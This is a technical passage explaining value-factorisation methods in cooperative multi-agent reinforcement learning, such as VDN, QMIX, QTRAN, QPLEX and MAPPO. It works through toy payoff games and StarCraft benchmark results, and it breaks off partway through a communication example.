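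Both agents get the same correction, even if only one of them earned the reward. But over many attempts, the corrections add up differently for each agent. An agent's network can predict only rewards related to its own observations and actions. If a teammate's deliveries have nothing to do with what the agent sees or does, the corrections they cause push its predictions up as often as down.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, worked out where this process leads. If every agent can identify the state, and the agents choose independently and try every action, the best-fitting value for agent i is

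Q_i(s, a_i) = M(s, a_i) − ((n − 1) / n) M(s)

M(s, a_i) is the team's average result when agent i takes action a_i, and M(s) is the average over all joint actions in the data. An action therefore gets a high value if the team does better than usual when the agent takes it. If a team of two agents earns 10 whatever they do, each agent gets a value of 10 − 5 = 5. The agents' values can also shift by constants that sum to zero, but this doesn't change which action has the highest value for each agent.

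Sunehag and colleagues saw such a division in a game called Fetch, where two agents carry objects across a maze. The team earns 3 points for a pick-up and 5 for a drop-off, and the agents aren't told which of them earned the points. In a trained team, each agent's value still rose mainly before its own pick-ups and drop-offs. Across seven maze tasks, teams that used VDN clearly outperformed both independent learners and central learners. But in the version of Fetch with a single narrow corridor, one VDN agent still became lazy when the two had separate networks. Sharing one network helped.

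### When agents can choose alone

VDN's agents can act without a central controller because each term of the sum depends on one agent's action. To maximise the sum, each agent just maximises its own term. *QTRAN* (2019) gave the general condition a name, individual-global-max (IGM):

argmax Q_tot = (argmax Q_1, …, argmax Q_n)

Here argmax means the action with the highest value. Under this condition, the team's best joint action consists of each agent's own best action. The agents' values don't have to predict anything accurately, as long as each agent's right action ranks highest.

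A sum satisfies this condition, but so do many other functions. Rashid and colleagues noticed that it is enough for the joint value never to fall when one agent's value rises:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

This property is called monotonicity, and it is sufficient to ensure that the agents' separate choices maximise Q_tot. Suppose the team starts from any joint action and agent 1 switches to the action with the highest Q_1. Q_1 rises or stays the same, so Q_tot cannot fall. The same is true as each of the other agents switches in turn to its own highest-valued action. Once every agent has switched, Q_tot is at least as high as it was at the start. Since this works from any starting point, no joint action has a higher Q_tot than the one the agents reach.

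If one agent's value counted negatively toward the team's, the agents' separate choices would not maximize the team value. With Q_tot = Q_1 − Q_2, for example, the team would do best if agent 2 took the action with the lowest Q_2, but agent 2 would take the one with the highest.

Monotonicity also makes training computationally feasible. The Q-learning update needs the value of the best next joint action. In the battle with 27 marines, the training procedure can find it by comparing 972 values instead of 10⁴².

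### The parts of QMIX

Each agent has a network that scores its possible actions. The network takes in the agent's current observation and last action. It also carries forward a memory of 64 numbers, so the scores can reflect what the agent saw earlier. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, all agents share this network, and each adds its own identity number to the input.

The mixing network takes the list q of the values of the agents' chosen actions, and passes it through one hidden layer of 32 units:

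h = ELU( W₁(s) q + b₁(s) )

Q_tot = W₂(s) h + b₂(s)

W₁ and W₂ are weights, which multiply their inputs, and b₁ and b₂ are biases, which the network adds. The ELU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and maps negative ones to values between −1 and 0. Its output rises whenever its input does. Without ELU, Q_tot would be a weighted sum of the agents' values.

Hypernetworks calculate the weights and biases from the global state s, so they change as the state changes. In StarCraft, s includes the position and health of every unit on the map. QMIX takes the absolute value of each weight, so raising an agent's value never lowers Q_tot. The biases can have either sign, because adding a constant doesn't change this.

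Hypernetworks let Q_tot depend on the state in any way. Feeding the state into the mixing network alongside the agents' values would be simpler, but the non-negative weights would then force Q_tot to rise with every number in the state, including the enemy's health.

Through this mixing, QMIX learns how much each agent's value should count in each state. Suppose a team consists of a marine and a medic. When a soldier near the medic is wounded, the mixing network might calculate 0.5 Q_marine + 2 Q_medic. When nobody is hurt, it might calculate 1.5 Q_marine + 0.1 Q_medic. In VDN, both would always count equally. Because of the ELU function, the marine's influence can also depend on how high the medic's value is. But no agent's influence can be negative, so QMIX can't fully represent a task in which one agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment.

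The agents never see s, so if two states look the same to an agent, it ranks its actions the same way in both, and no mixing network can correct that. *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) points out that the theory behind methods like QMIX describes values based on the agents' histories, while the programs also use the state, and analyses what this difference means for the theory.

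### Learning through the team's error

QMIX trains all these networks together by minimising one loss,

L = Σ ( y − Q_tot )², where y = r + γ max Q_tot(next step)

The sum runs over transitions from a replay buffer that holds the last 5,000 episodes. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that to calculate the maximum, each agent picks its highest-valued next action and the mixing network combines those values. QMIX does this calculation with an older copy of the networks, which it replaces every 200 episodes, so that the target y doesn't shift with every update.

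Backpropagation then gives each agent a correction proportional to

( y − Q_tot ) × ∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i

The first factor is the team's error, which is the same for everyone. The second is how much agent i's value counts in this state. Suppose the marine and the medic do better than expected, with an error of 4. If a soldier was wounded, the marine's correction is 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the medic's is 4 × 2 = 8. If nobody was hurt, the corrections are 4 × 1.5 = 6 and 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. The same error therefore leads to different corrections for different agents, depending on the state. The hypernetworks learn from the same error, so these weights improve along with the agents' values.

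QMIX uses the mixing network only during training. Afterwards, each agent scores its own actions and takes the best one. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026), which applies QMIX to control problems, discards the mixing network once training ends. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) applies the same arrangement to teams of language models, with a mixing network for training and separate choices afterwards.

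QMIX agents send no messages during the task. A StarCraft unit can see teammates within a certain range as part of its ordinary observation, but any other coordination comes from training, through the shared error. If a team wins more often when one unit shields another, the shared error raises the value of shielding, and the unit later does it without being asked.

Agents could even train in separate places over a low-bandwidth connection, by sending their action values to a central mixing network and receiving corrections in return, according to *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020).

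### A game that VDN gets wrong

Rashid and colleagues designed a small game to show what the mixing network adds to a plain sum. Two agents play for two steps. In the first, agent 1 chooses between two branches, and agent 2's action has no effect. In the second step, both agents choose A or B and receive a shared reward. The first branch pays 7 whatever they do. The second pays as follows:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
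|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1: B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is to take the second branch and for both agents to play B, which earns 8.

During training, the agents chose at random, so they tried every combination equally often. An independent learner averages over its partner's choices, so in the second branch it values A at (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 and B at (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5. The independent learners reached almost exactly these values. Because the second branch appears to be worth only 4.5, agent 1 takes the certain 7.

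VDN has to fit the four payoffs with a sum. The overall average payoff is 2.5, so Wang and colleagues' formula gives each agent a value of 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75 for A and 4.5 − 1.25 = 3.25 for B. The fitted payoffs are −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. Each is wrong by 1.5, and no other sum has a smaller total squared error. In any sum, the values of AA and BB together must equal those of AB and BA together, but the actual payoffs for AA and BB add up to 8, while those for AB and BA add up to 2.

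VDN still ranks BB highest, so its agents would play the second branch correctly if they got there. But one step earlier, Agent 1 compares 7 for the first branch with 6.5 for the second and wrongly takes the first. An error in the size of a value can therefore cause a wrong earlier decision, even when the later actions are ranked correctly.

QMIX can fit all four payoffs. Suppose each agent gives A a value of 0 and B a value of 1, and let x be the sum of the two values. The function

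Q_tot = x + 6 max(0, x − 1)

gives 0, 1, 1 and 8, and never falls as x rises. The mixing network can learn a curve of roughly this shape. The table shows the joint values after training. The values of the first choice are slightly lower than the payoffs because of a discount of 0.99.

| | First branch | Second branch | AA | AB | BA | BB | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct values | 6.93 | 7.92 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
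| VDN | 6.94 | 6.35 | −1.87 | 2.31 | 2.33 | 6.51 | 7 |
| QMIX | 6.93 | 7.92 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 8 |

In this game, the higher reward depends on the curve. A version of QMIX that could only form weighted sums earned 7, even though its weights depended on the state, while a version with the curve but fixed weights earned 8.

### The StarCraft battles

The main tests were battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit and the game's program controls the enemy. The team earns points for damage, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, all scaled so that a perfect battle earns 20. Rashid and colleagues first used six battles between equal armies, with 20 training runs per method. They also tested a simple rule in which every unit attacks the nearest enemy until that enemy dies.

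Independent learners failed to win consistently in any of the six battles. VDN matched QMIX in a battle of eight marines against eight, where the simple rule already won 95% of the time. QMIX outperformed VDN by the most in two of the battles with mixed units, where VDN did worse than the simple rule, which won 45% and 70% of the time. The two methods also learned different tactics. Stalkers shoot from a distance and are vulnerable to Zealots, which fight at close range. QMIX's Zealots blocked the enemy's Zealots while its Stalkers fired from safety. In the smaller of the mixed battles, VDN's units ran to the left and then attacked whatever came into range.

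Rashid and colleagues' 2020 paper extended the tests to the 14 battles now known as the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), many of them against larger armies. By the end of training, independent learners won an average of 31% of their games, VDN 53% and QMIX 65%. But in a battle with 24 units on each side, QMIX came last of the three with 85%, behind VDN with 94% and independent learners with 99%.

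### What the mixing network had learned

QMIX differs from VDN in two main ways. Its mixing depends on the state and can be nonlinear. The 2018 paper concluded that both differences were necessary in battles with mixed unit types. The 2020 paper examined this more closely in three battles where QMIX had a large lead.

Adding a term based on the state to VDN's sum improved its performance, as did giving its agents larger networks, but neither change brought it to QMIX's level. A version of QMIX with a single layer of weights and no curve matched the full version in the easiest battle and fell behind in the other two. These results seemed to confirm that the curve mattered.

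Rashid and colleagues plotted the functions that the mixing networks had learned and found that they were almost straight lines. In a battle of two large walkers against 64 small enemies, a clear curve appeared only near the end of an episode. They then tested a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them. Like the single-layer version, it can represent only weighted sums, yet it recovered most of QMIX's advantage. The second layer apparently helps by making good weights easier to find, as it also did in a separate test on random data.

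So the two-step game shows an ability that QMIX rarely needed in the StarCraft battles. Most of its gain there came from learning how much weight to give each agent in each state.

### How much of the lead came from the settings

In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) tuned VDN and QMIX with equal care. They changed the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the networks' weights), extended the targets several steps ahead, and lengthened exploration in one of the hardest battles. The table compares median win rates from the two papers, in percent.

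| Battle | Independent, 2020 | VDN, 2020 | QMIX, 2020 | VDN, tuned | QMIX, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7 | 21 | 58 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 45 | 91 | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 49 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0 | 1 | 69 | 96 | 100 |
| 8 mixed units against 9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 43 | 75 |
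| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 0 | 0 | 3 | 87 | 84 |
| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0 | 0 | 1 | 98 | 100 |

With tuning, most of QMIX's lead over VDN disappeared. Across the nine battles in Hu and colleagues' comparison, one of which is not shown here, QMIX averaged 94% and VDN 90%. Nearly all of that difference comes from the battle of eight mixed units against nine. Without that battle, both average between 96% and 97%.

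Hu and colleagues attribute VDN's success to the reward, which is mostly for damage and kills. That reward can be divided among the units that earned it, so adding up the agents' values already comes close to the correct joint value. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that payoffs in SMAC and its successor, SMACv2, are nearly monotonic. In such tasks, the non-negative weights may even speed up learning, because they rule out many wrong ways of combining the agents' values. When Hu and colleagues removed this restriction from two actor-critic methods that don't need it to choose actions, performance got worse.

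QMIX remains a common baseline, and *MA-JEPA* (2026) runs it with Hu and colleagues' tuned code. But QMIX's published results vary so much that a single figure is weak evidence of how well the method performs. Tuned QMIX won 84% of battles between six Hydralisks and eight Zealots, while *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a QMIX win rate of 12.8% in the same scenario and *MAGIC* (2026) reports 58.6%.

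Recent comparisons often put QMIX behind on-policy methods. In *MAGIC*, QMIX had an average win rate of 64.8% across six battles, compared with 73.3% for MAPPO, an on-policy actor-critic method. In *VolleyBots* (2025), where simulated drones play volleyball, MAPPO and two other on-policy methods completed all three cooperative tasks, and QMIX completed none. MADDPG, which has no mixing network, also failed. QMIX and MADDPG both learn off-policy, as did the methods that struggled in the paper's single-drone tests, so the failure may have little to do with how QMIX divides the team's reward.

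## Which relationships between agents does QMIX miss, and what do other methods do about them?

QMIX cannot represent a joint value in which one agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, as Rashid and colleagues noted when they introduced the method. This limit follows from monotonicity, which means that a higher agent value can never lower the joint value, Q_tot. If an agent values action A above action B, Q_tot must be at least as high for A as for B, whatever the teammates do. QMIX can therefore fit a payoff exactly only if each agent can rank its actions in one order that holds whatever its teammates do.

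Two robots lifting a sheet of glass can't rank their actions independently of each other, because each should lift only if the other does. This limit applies only when they choose simultaneously. A robot that sees its partner start to lift has a new observation and can rank its actions differently.

### A penalty for acting alone

The 2019 paper *QTRAN* reduced the problem to a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C once and receive a shared reward.

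| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 should choose A if agent 2 chooses A, but A is agent 1's worst choice if agent 2 chooses B or C.

Suppose the agents try all nine pairs equally often. A then earns an average of (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while B and C each earn (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. The average over all pairs is −4.44. Wang and colleagues' formula gives each agent's VDN values as −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11 for A and −4 + 2.22 = −1.78 for B or C. The sums are −6.2 for the best pair and −3.6 for each of the four safe pairs, so the agents choose a safe pair and get 0 instead of 8. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation, where an action gets a low value because it goes badly with most of the partner's actions, even though it goes very well with one.

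QMIX can bend the sum, but in *QTRAN*'s test it also ended up at 0. The table compares the payoffs with three fits.

| | Payoff | VDN, best fit | QMIX, as trained | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 8 | −6.2 | −8.1 | 8 |
| Only one chooses A | −12 | −4.9 | −8.1 | −6 |
| Neither chooses A | 0 | −3.6 | 0.0 | −6 |
| Total squared error | 0 | 455 | 320 | 288 |

The last column shows that monotonicity alone doesn't explain QMIX's result in this game. A function that gives the best pair 8 and every other pair −6 is monotonic, has a smaller error than the one QMIX learned, and would lead both agents to choose A. Training probably missed this function because A's low average pushes A's value down early. Once A ranks last for both agents, small changes no longer reduce the error.

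In a slightly different game, QMIX fails to find the best joint action even with perfect training. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* raises the payoff for both agents choosing B to 3 and for both choosing C to 5, and leaves the rest unchanged. The best monotonic fit has a total squared error of 326 and leads the agents to choose C, for a reward of 5. The best monotonic fit that leads them to the highest reward, 8, has an error of 410.

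### How exploration changes the result

These errors weight every pair of actions equally, but a real replay buffer contains more of the pairs that the agents choose more often. Suppose each agent independently plays A with probability p. An agent that plays A then earns 8p − 12(1 − p) = 20p − 12 on average, and one that plays B or C earns −12p. A is better only when p exceeds 0.375. Agents that explore completely at random have p = 0.333, so VDN leads them to choose B or C instead. The best monotonic fit favours A once p exceeds about 0.32, just below the random rate.

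Once the agents prefer B, exploration does little to correct them. If each agent makes 5% of its choices at random, it plays A about once in 60 attempts, and both play it about once in 3,600, so nearly every time an agent tries A, the team loses 12. If the agents had happened to prefer A at the start, they would have kept preferring it with the same amount of exploration.

In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained QMIX with this kind of mostly greedy exploration on a version of the game that pays 12 for the best pair. With that payoff, all three actions earn the same average under random play. QMIX still learned a value of −12 for the best pair and chose the safe actions.

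QMIX can always represent the right policy, even when it can't represent the right values, because a monotonic function can give any chosen pair of actions the highest value. In this game, it only has to rank A first for both agents. Most remedies therefore change the target that the agents' values have to fit.

### Correcting a sum where it matters

QTRAN, the method, trains a separate network to predict the joint value without any restriction. It also adds up the agents' own values, as VDN does, but it doesn't require the sum to match the joint value everywhere. Instead, it requires

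Q_1 + … + Q_n − Q_joint + V = 0 for the agents' own best actions

Q_1 + … + Q_n − Q_joint + V ≥ 0 for all other joint actions

Here V is a learned correction for the information that each agent lacks. It depends on what the agents have observed but not on their actions. In the three-action game the agents see everything, so V can be zero.

Under these conditions, the sum must be correct for the chosen pair of actions but may be too high for any other pair. In *QTRAN*'s test, the agents valued A at 3.84 and 4.16, for a sum of 8.00. When only one agent chose A, the sum was as high as 6.13, although the true payoff was −12. That error of about 18 did not change the agents' choice, because 6.13 is still less than 8.00.

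But this freedom makes training less stable, because the sum for a terrible action may come close to the sum for the best one. A second version, QTRAN-alt, widens that gap by requiring the sum to be exact for at least one of an agent's actions, given what the others do. The paper tested both versions on a hunting task in which predators earned 1 for catching a prey together and lost up to 1.5 when one of them caught it alone. With four predators and the largest penalty, VDN and QMIX learned to run away from the prey. The basic version of QTRAN never reached a positive reward, and QTRAN-alt was still improving after 10 million steps.

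According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the proofs in the QTRAN paper show only that the method satisfies the individual-global-max condition. They don't show that QTRAN can represent every task that satisfies the condition, although some readers took them to. The same source reports that more recent methods often outperform QTRAN.

### Giving good joint actions more weight

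Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, kept the monotonic mixing network and changed the loss to

L = Σ w(s, **a**) ( y − Q_tot )²

The weight w is 1 for joint actions that might be the best and a smaller number α for the rest. In the three-action game with α = 0.1, the fit that leads to the 8 has a weighted error of 0.1 × 288 = 28.8, while the best fit that ranks A last has a weighted error of about 114. With equal weights, the errors were 288 and 320, so weighting makes the first fit's advantage much larger.

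It is hard to know which joint actions should get the full weight. One version of the method gives it to any joint action that seems better than the agents' current choice. The other, called optimistic weighting, gives it to any joint action that Q_tot undervalues. Both versions need a second network, without the monotonic restriction, to estimate the true values of joint actions. The agents use this network only in training, but it adds computation and another source of error.

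Rashid and colleagues tested Weighted QMIX on a task that Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson designed, with eight predators and eight prey. The team earned 10 when two predators attacked the same prey together and, in this test, lost 2 when a predator attacked alone. Both versions of Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN did, but QMIX failed to solve it. QMIX also failed when it was given only the weights or only the second network.

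In StarCraft, the weights mainly made training less sensitive to exploration. Ordinary QMIX is trained to fit all the poor joint actions that exploring agents take. In a battle with 24 agents, it failed when the exploration period was lengthened from 50,000 to 1 million steps, while Weighted QMIX succeeded with both. In another battle, Corridor, only ordinary QMIX with the long exploration period won any games. Weighted QMIX did much better there after Rashid and colleagues redesigned its second network, so the original design caused at least part of the failure. The right α varied from 0.1 for the predators to 0.5 or 0.75 in StarCraft, and setting it too low hurt performance considerably.

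Weighted QMIX provably finds the best joint action in an idealised setting. However, *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which no value of α keeps the practical method at the best joint action. The two results are apparently compatible because several joint actions can tie for the highest Q_tot while the agents' own values point to a worse one.

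### Separating the best value from the losses

QPLEX, which Wang, Ren and colleagues published in 2021, can represent any joint value that satisfies the individual-global-max condition. It splits the joint value into the value of the agents' preferred actions and an advantage, which is the loss from departing from them. In a simplified form,

Q_tot = Σ_i max Q_i + Σ_i w_i(s, **a**) ( Q_i(a_i) − max Q_i ), with w_i ≥ 0

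The differences in brackets are never positive, so no joint action can have a higher value than the one in which every agent takes its preferred action. Unlike QMIX's weights, w_i can depend on every agent's action. Suppose each of two agents values A at 4 and B or C at 3. If both choose A, the joint value is 8. If one switches to B or C, its own value falls by 1, and a weight of 20 lowers the joint value to −12. If both switch, each agent's value falls by 1, and a weight of 4 on each lowers the joint value to 0. QPLEX can therefore fit all nine payoffs exactly.

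But it fits them only if the agents already rank A first. If both agents rank B first instead, no pair of choices can be given a higher value than both choosing B, not even the pair worth 8. The squared error is smallest when these two pairs are both given a value of 4, halfway between 0 and 8, and the weights make all the other pairs exact. No small change to the values or weights reduces this error, so the agents keep choosing B and earn 0.

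*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* found traps like this in other games, including a game that QMIX solves easily. These traps may explain why QPLEX failed when Rashid and colleagues ran it on the task with eight predators in 2020, even though it could represent the correct values.

### Scoring pairs of agents

Deep coordination graphs take a more direct approach. Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson introduced them in *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2020), where the joint value includes a score for each linked pair of agents as well as for each agent:

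Q_tot = Σ_i f_i(a_i) + Σ_(i,j) f_ij(a_i, a_j)

With two agents, the pair score f_12 can hold the nine payoffs of the three-action game. A team of eight agents with six actions each has 28 pairs, with 36 combinations of actions per pair. This gives 1,008 pair scores, compared with about 1.7 million joint actions.

An agent can no longer choose alone, because its best action depends on its partners' choices. The agents find a good joint action by passing messages. For each action a_j that its neighbour might take, agent i sends

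m_ij(a_j) = max over a_i of [ f_i(a_i) + f_ij(a_i, a_j) + Σ_k m_ki(a_i) ]

where k runs over agent i's other neighbours. The message tells agent j the best total that agent i's side of the graph can reach for each of j's actions. In the three-action game, agent 1 sends 8 for A, 0 for B and 0 for C. Agent 2 therefore chooses A, and the message in the other direction leads agent 1 to do the same.

If the graph has no loops, this procedure finds the joint action with the highest Q_tot after enough rounds. With loops, it is only approximate. In the 2020 tests, predators with links between all pairs kept catching prey at penalties where VDN and QMIX failed. However, the agents need a working channel or a central computer every time they act. Pair scores also can't represent every task in which three or more agents must act together.

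### Dropping the restriction, or choosing more than once

*Beyond Monotonicity* removes the restriction altogether by letting QMIX's mixing weights take either sign, so nothing in the network guarantees that the agents' individual best actions make up the best joint action. Hu and colleagues argue that mostly greedy exploration alone corrects any mismatch. In the game with the payoff of 12, their agents learned all nine payoffs and both ranked A first. In a second game, their agents found the best reward, 12, while ordinary QMIX reached only 10.

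The paper also offers a proof, for games with a single state, that training will move away from any solution that fits every payoff but leads the agents to the wrong actions. The proof has a gap. Its loss is a weighted sum of squared errors, which can't be negative and is exactly zero at any such solution. Gradient descent can't reduce it further, so these solutions can't be unstable in the way the paper concludes. The paper's argument therefore rests on the experiments.

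Those experiments include three StarCraft battles and three football tasks, with five runs each, and the unrestricted method did better than QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN. But it differed from QMIX in two other ways. It added a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, and its targets used the next action the agents had taken, because finding the best one would have required too much computation. Hu and colleagues report that more exploration helped the unrestricted network but not ordinary QMIX.

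Multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), the method proposed in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the monotonic network but lets the agents revise their choice before acting. In each new round, the network fits only the improvement over the previous choice:

max( Q(**a**) − Q(previous choice), 0 )

In the game where perfect QMIX earns 5, the second round subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with zero. Only the best pair of actions still has a positive value, 3, and a monotonic function can fit the new payoffs exactly.

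The paper's experiments on this task used eight predators and penalties of 0, 2 and 5. All methods did well without a penalty, and Weighted QMIX still worked at a penalty of 2. At 5, predators trained with the older methods mostly stopped attacking, and MRVF did best. Nearly half of its final decisions came from the second round. However, its agents need to know the whole team's previous choice, and a joint network has to determine when to stop. Unlike QMIX, MRVF therefore requires exchanging information at every step, so the results don't show what agents could achieve by choosing alone.

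### The reply from tuning

These remedies look less necessary on ordinary benchmarks. The 2021 tuning study by Hu, Harding and colleagues, which brought VDN close to QMIX, also compared QMIX with successors including QPLEX and Weighted QMIX. With similar tuning, QMIX matched or beat them in StarCraft, so much of the progress reported in the newer papers came from tuning.

That doesn't settle how QMIX compares on tasks with large penalties, where no setting lets a monotonic function fit the payoffs. Researchers also disagree about the best settings. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used one-step targets for every method, because longer ones badly hurt results in one battle and brought no measurable gain in the others. With those settings, QTRAN came last in five of the StarCraft battles and QPLEX in three, although both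 can represent more functions than QMIX, which came last in only one.

### MAPPO

A larger challenge came from a method that doesn't divide up the joint value at all. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022) tested MAPPO, which applies a standard single-agent method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to teams. Each agent's actor sees only its own observations, while a central critic sees more of the state during training. The actor maximises

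min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage of the action taken, and ρ is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With ε = 0.2, a good action stops gaining from the update once its probability has risen by 20%. This keeps each policy, and so each teammate's environment, from changing too fast.

MAPPO needs neither a mixing network nor the individual-global-max condition, because each actor already specifies how its agent acts. Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO often matched or outperformed off-policy methods on StarCraft, football, the card game Hanabi and simple simulated worlds. However, it can't reuse old experience the way QMIX does, which is a disadvantage when collecting data is slow.

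MAPPO does not solve the three-action game, though. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* observes that such methods still divide the team's behaviour into one set of action probabilities per agent. If two actors start out choosing at random, each plays A a third of the time. A is better than the other actions only when the partner plays it more than 37.5% of the time, so A has a negative advantage for both actors. On average, the updates make A rarer, which lowers its advantage further. A more accurate critic doesn't help, because A really does do badly with the partner's current policy.

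### What SMACv2 changed

In the original StarCraft benchmark, SMAC, the units and their starting positions hardly varied, so a team could win by memorising a sequence of moves. This weakness affects all these comparisons. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2023) trained agents that could see little more than the number of steps since the start of the battle, and these agents still won a fair share of games in many scenarios.

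SMACv2 draws the unit types and starting positions at random for each battle and gives units more realistic ranges for sight and attack, so a team has to respond to what it observes. A tactic that protects a particular pair of Stalkers is of little use if the next battle has none.

These changes make the benchmark a better test of partial observability and generalisation, but they don't add a penalty for failed coordination. In the battle of three Stalkers against five Zealots, for example, 750 of the 1,000 available points come from damage. If one unit picks a poor target, the team deals a little less damage in that step and can correct the mistake in the next. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with two units that can attack any of three enemies, one weaker than the others.

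| | Weak enemy | Enemy 2 | Enemy 3 | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak enemy | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Enemy 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Enemy 3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| No attack | −0.9 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

This payoff isn't monotonic, since each unit should attack whichever enemy its partner attacks. But if the partner chooses at random, attacking the weak enemy earns 0.875 on average, and attacking either of the others earns 0.775. Attacking the weak enemy is best on average, and the best pair of actions is for both units to attack it, so QMIX, VDN and independent learners can all find that pair.

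### Which limits matter in practice

In battles like these, partial observability limits QMIX's agents more than the mixing network's restrictions do. Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, identify it as the factor that holds back value decomposition. They kept QMIX's mixing network but gave the agents more information during training, while a second set of policies learned to copy the resulting behavior from local observations. In most of their hardest StarCraft scenarios, this second set, which didn't communicate, eventually did as well as the policies that did.

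The monotonic limit matters when a mismatch within a single step causes a large loss that the team can't undo, as with the sheet of glass or the lone predator. Adding agents makes the problem worse. The 2026 tests of MRVF included random games in which all the agents had to pick matching actions to avoid a loss. With three agents and five actions each, only 5 of the 125 joint actions earned a positive reward, and QMIX found one with roughly the smallest reward. With five agents, only 5 of 3,125 did, and the older methods rarely found any. With five agents and eight actions each, the proportion fell to 8 in 32,768, and even MRVF struggled because the agents almost never came across a positive reward to learn from.

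A designer with a simulator can check for this problem before choosing a method by fixing the teammates' actions in different ways and seeing whether an agent's best action changes. If it doesn't, or if a mismatch lowers the reward only slightly, tuned QMIX and MAPPO are the natural methods to try first. If mismatches lower the reward a lot, the choice depends largely on how much the agents can communicate. Weighted QMIX lets each agent choose its actions alone and can handle moderate penalties. Coordination graphs can represent the dependence between two agents directly, but they need messages at every step.

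## What do messages add to value decomposition?

In standard VDN and QMIX, agents do not communicate during the task. Researchers have since added communication in three ways. Some methods use messages as an extra input when computing each agent's Q-values, some use the record of which messages arrived to change how the mixing network combines those values, and some use QMIX to choose the links between agents.

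### Messages as an input to each agent's value

*Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) introduced NDQ, in which agents mostly act alone and occasionally send a short message. An encoder network turns the sender's history into a separate message for each receiver. Each agent computes its Q-values from its own history and the messages it receives, and a QMIX mixing network combines the agents' values as usual.

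The team's prediction error trains the encoder as well, but it doesn't discourage useless messages. NDQ therefore gives each sender i a second objective to maximise:

J_i = Σ_j [ I(A_j ; M_ij | T_j, M_(−i)j) − β H(M_ij) ]

Here A_j is the receiver's action, M_ij is the message, T_j is the receiver's history, and M_(−i)j is the set of messages it gets from everyone else. The first term, I, is the mutual information between message and action. It measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the receiver's action beyond what the receiver's history and other messages already reveal. The second term, H, is the entropy of the message, which is low if the sender nearly always sends the same thing. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes varied messages.

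Neither term is easy to compute, so NDQ minimises a loss that bounds them:

L_c = CE[ p(A_j | all histories) ‖ q(A_j | T_j, M_j) ] + β KL[ message ‖ N(0, 1) ]

The cross-entropy, CE, is low when the receiver's history and messages are enough to predict the action it would take if it knew every agent's history. The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the message's distribution is from random noise centred on zero. Each entry in a message is a random number with variance 1 around a mean μ that the encoder outputs, so the penalty is βμ²/2 per entry, and training pushes the means of useless entries towards zero. During the task, agents drop entries whose mean is below a threshold, and the receiver replaces them with zeros.

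A small task with three sensors in a row shows what this achieves. Sensors 1 and 2 can scan area 1, which always contains a target worth 20. Sensors 2 and 3 can scan area 2, where a target worth 30 appears half the time. Locating a target takes two sensors, each scan subtracts 5 from the reward, and sensor 1 can't see area 2.

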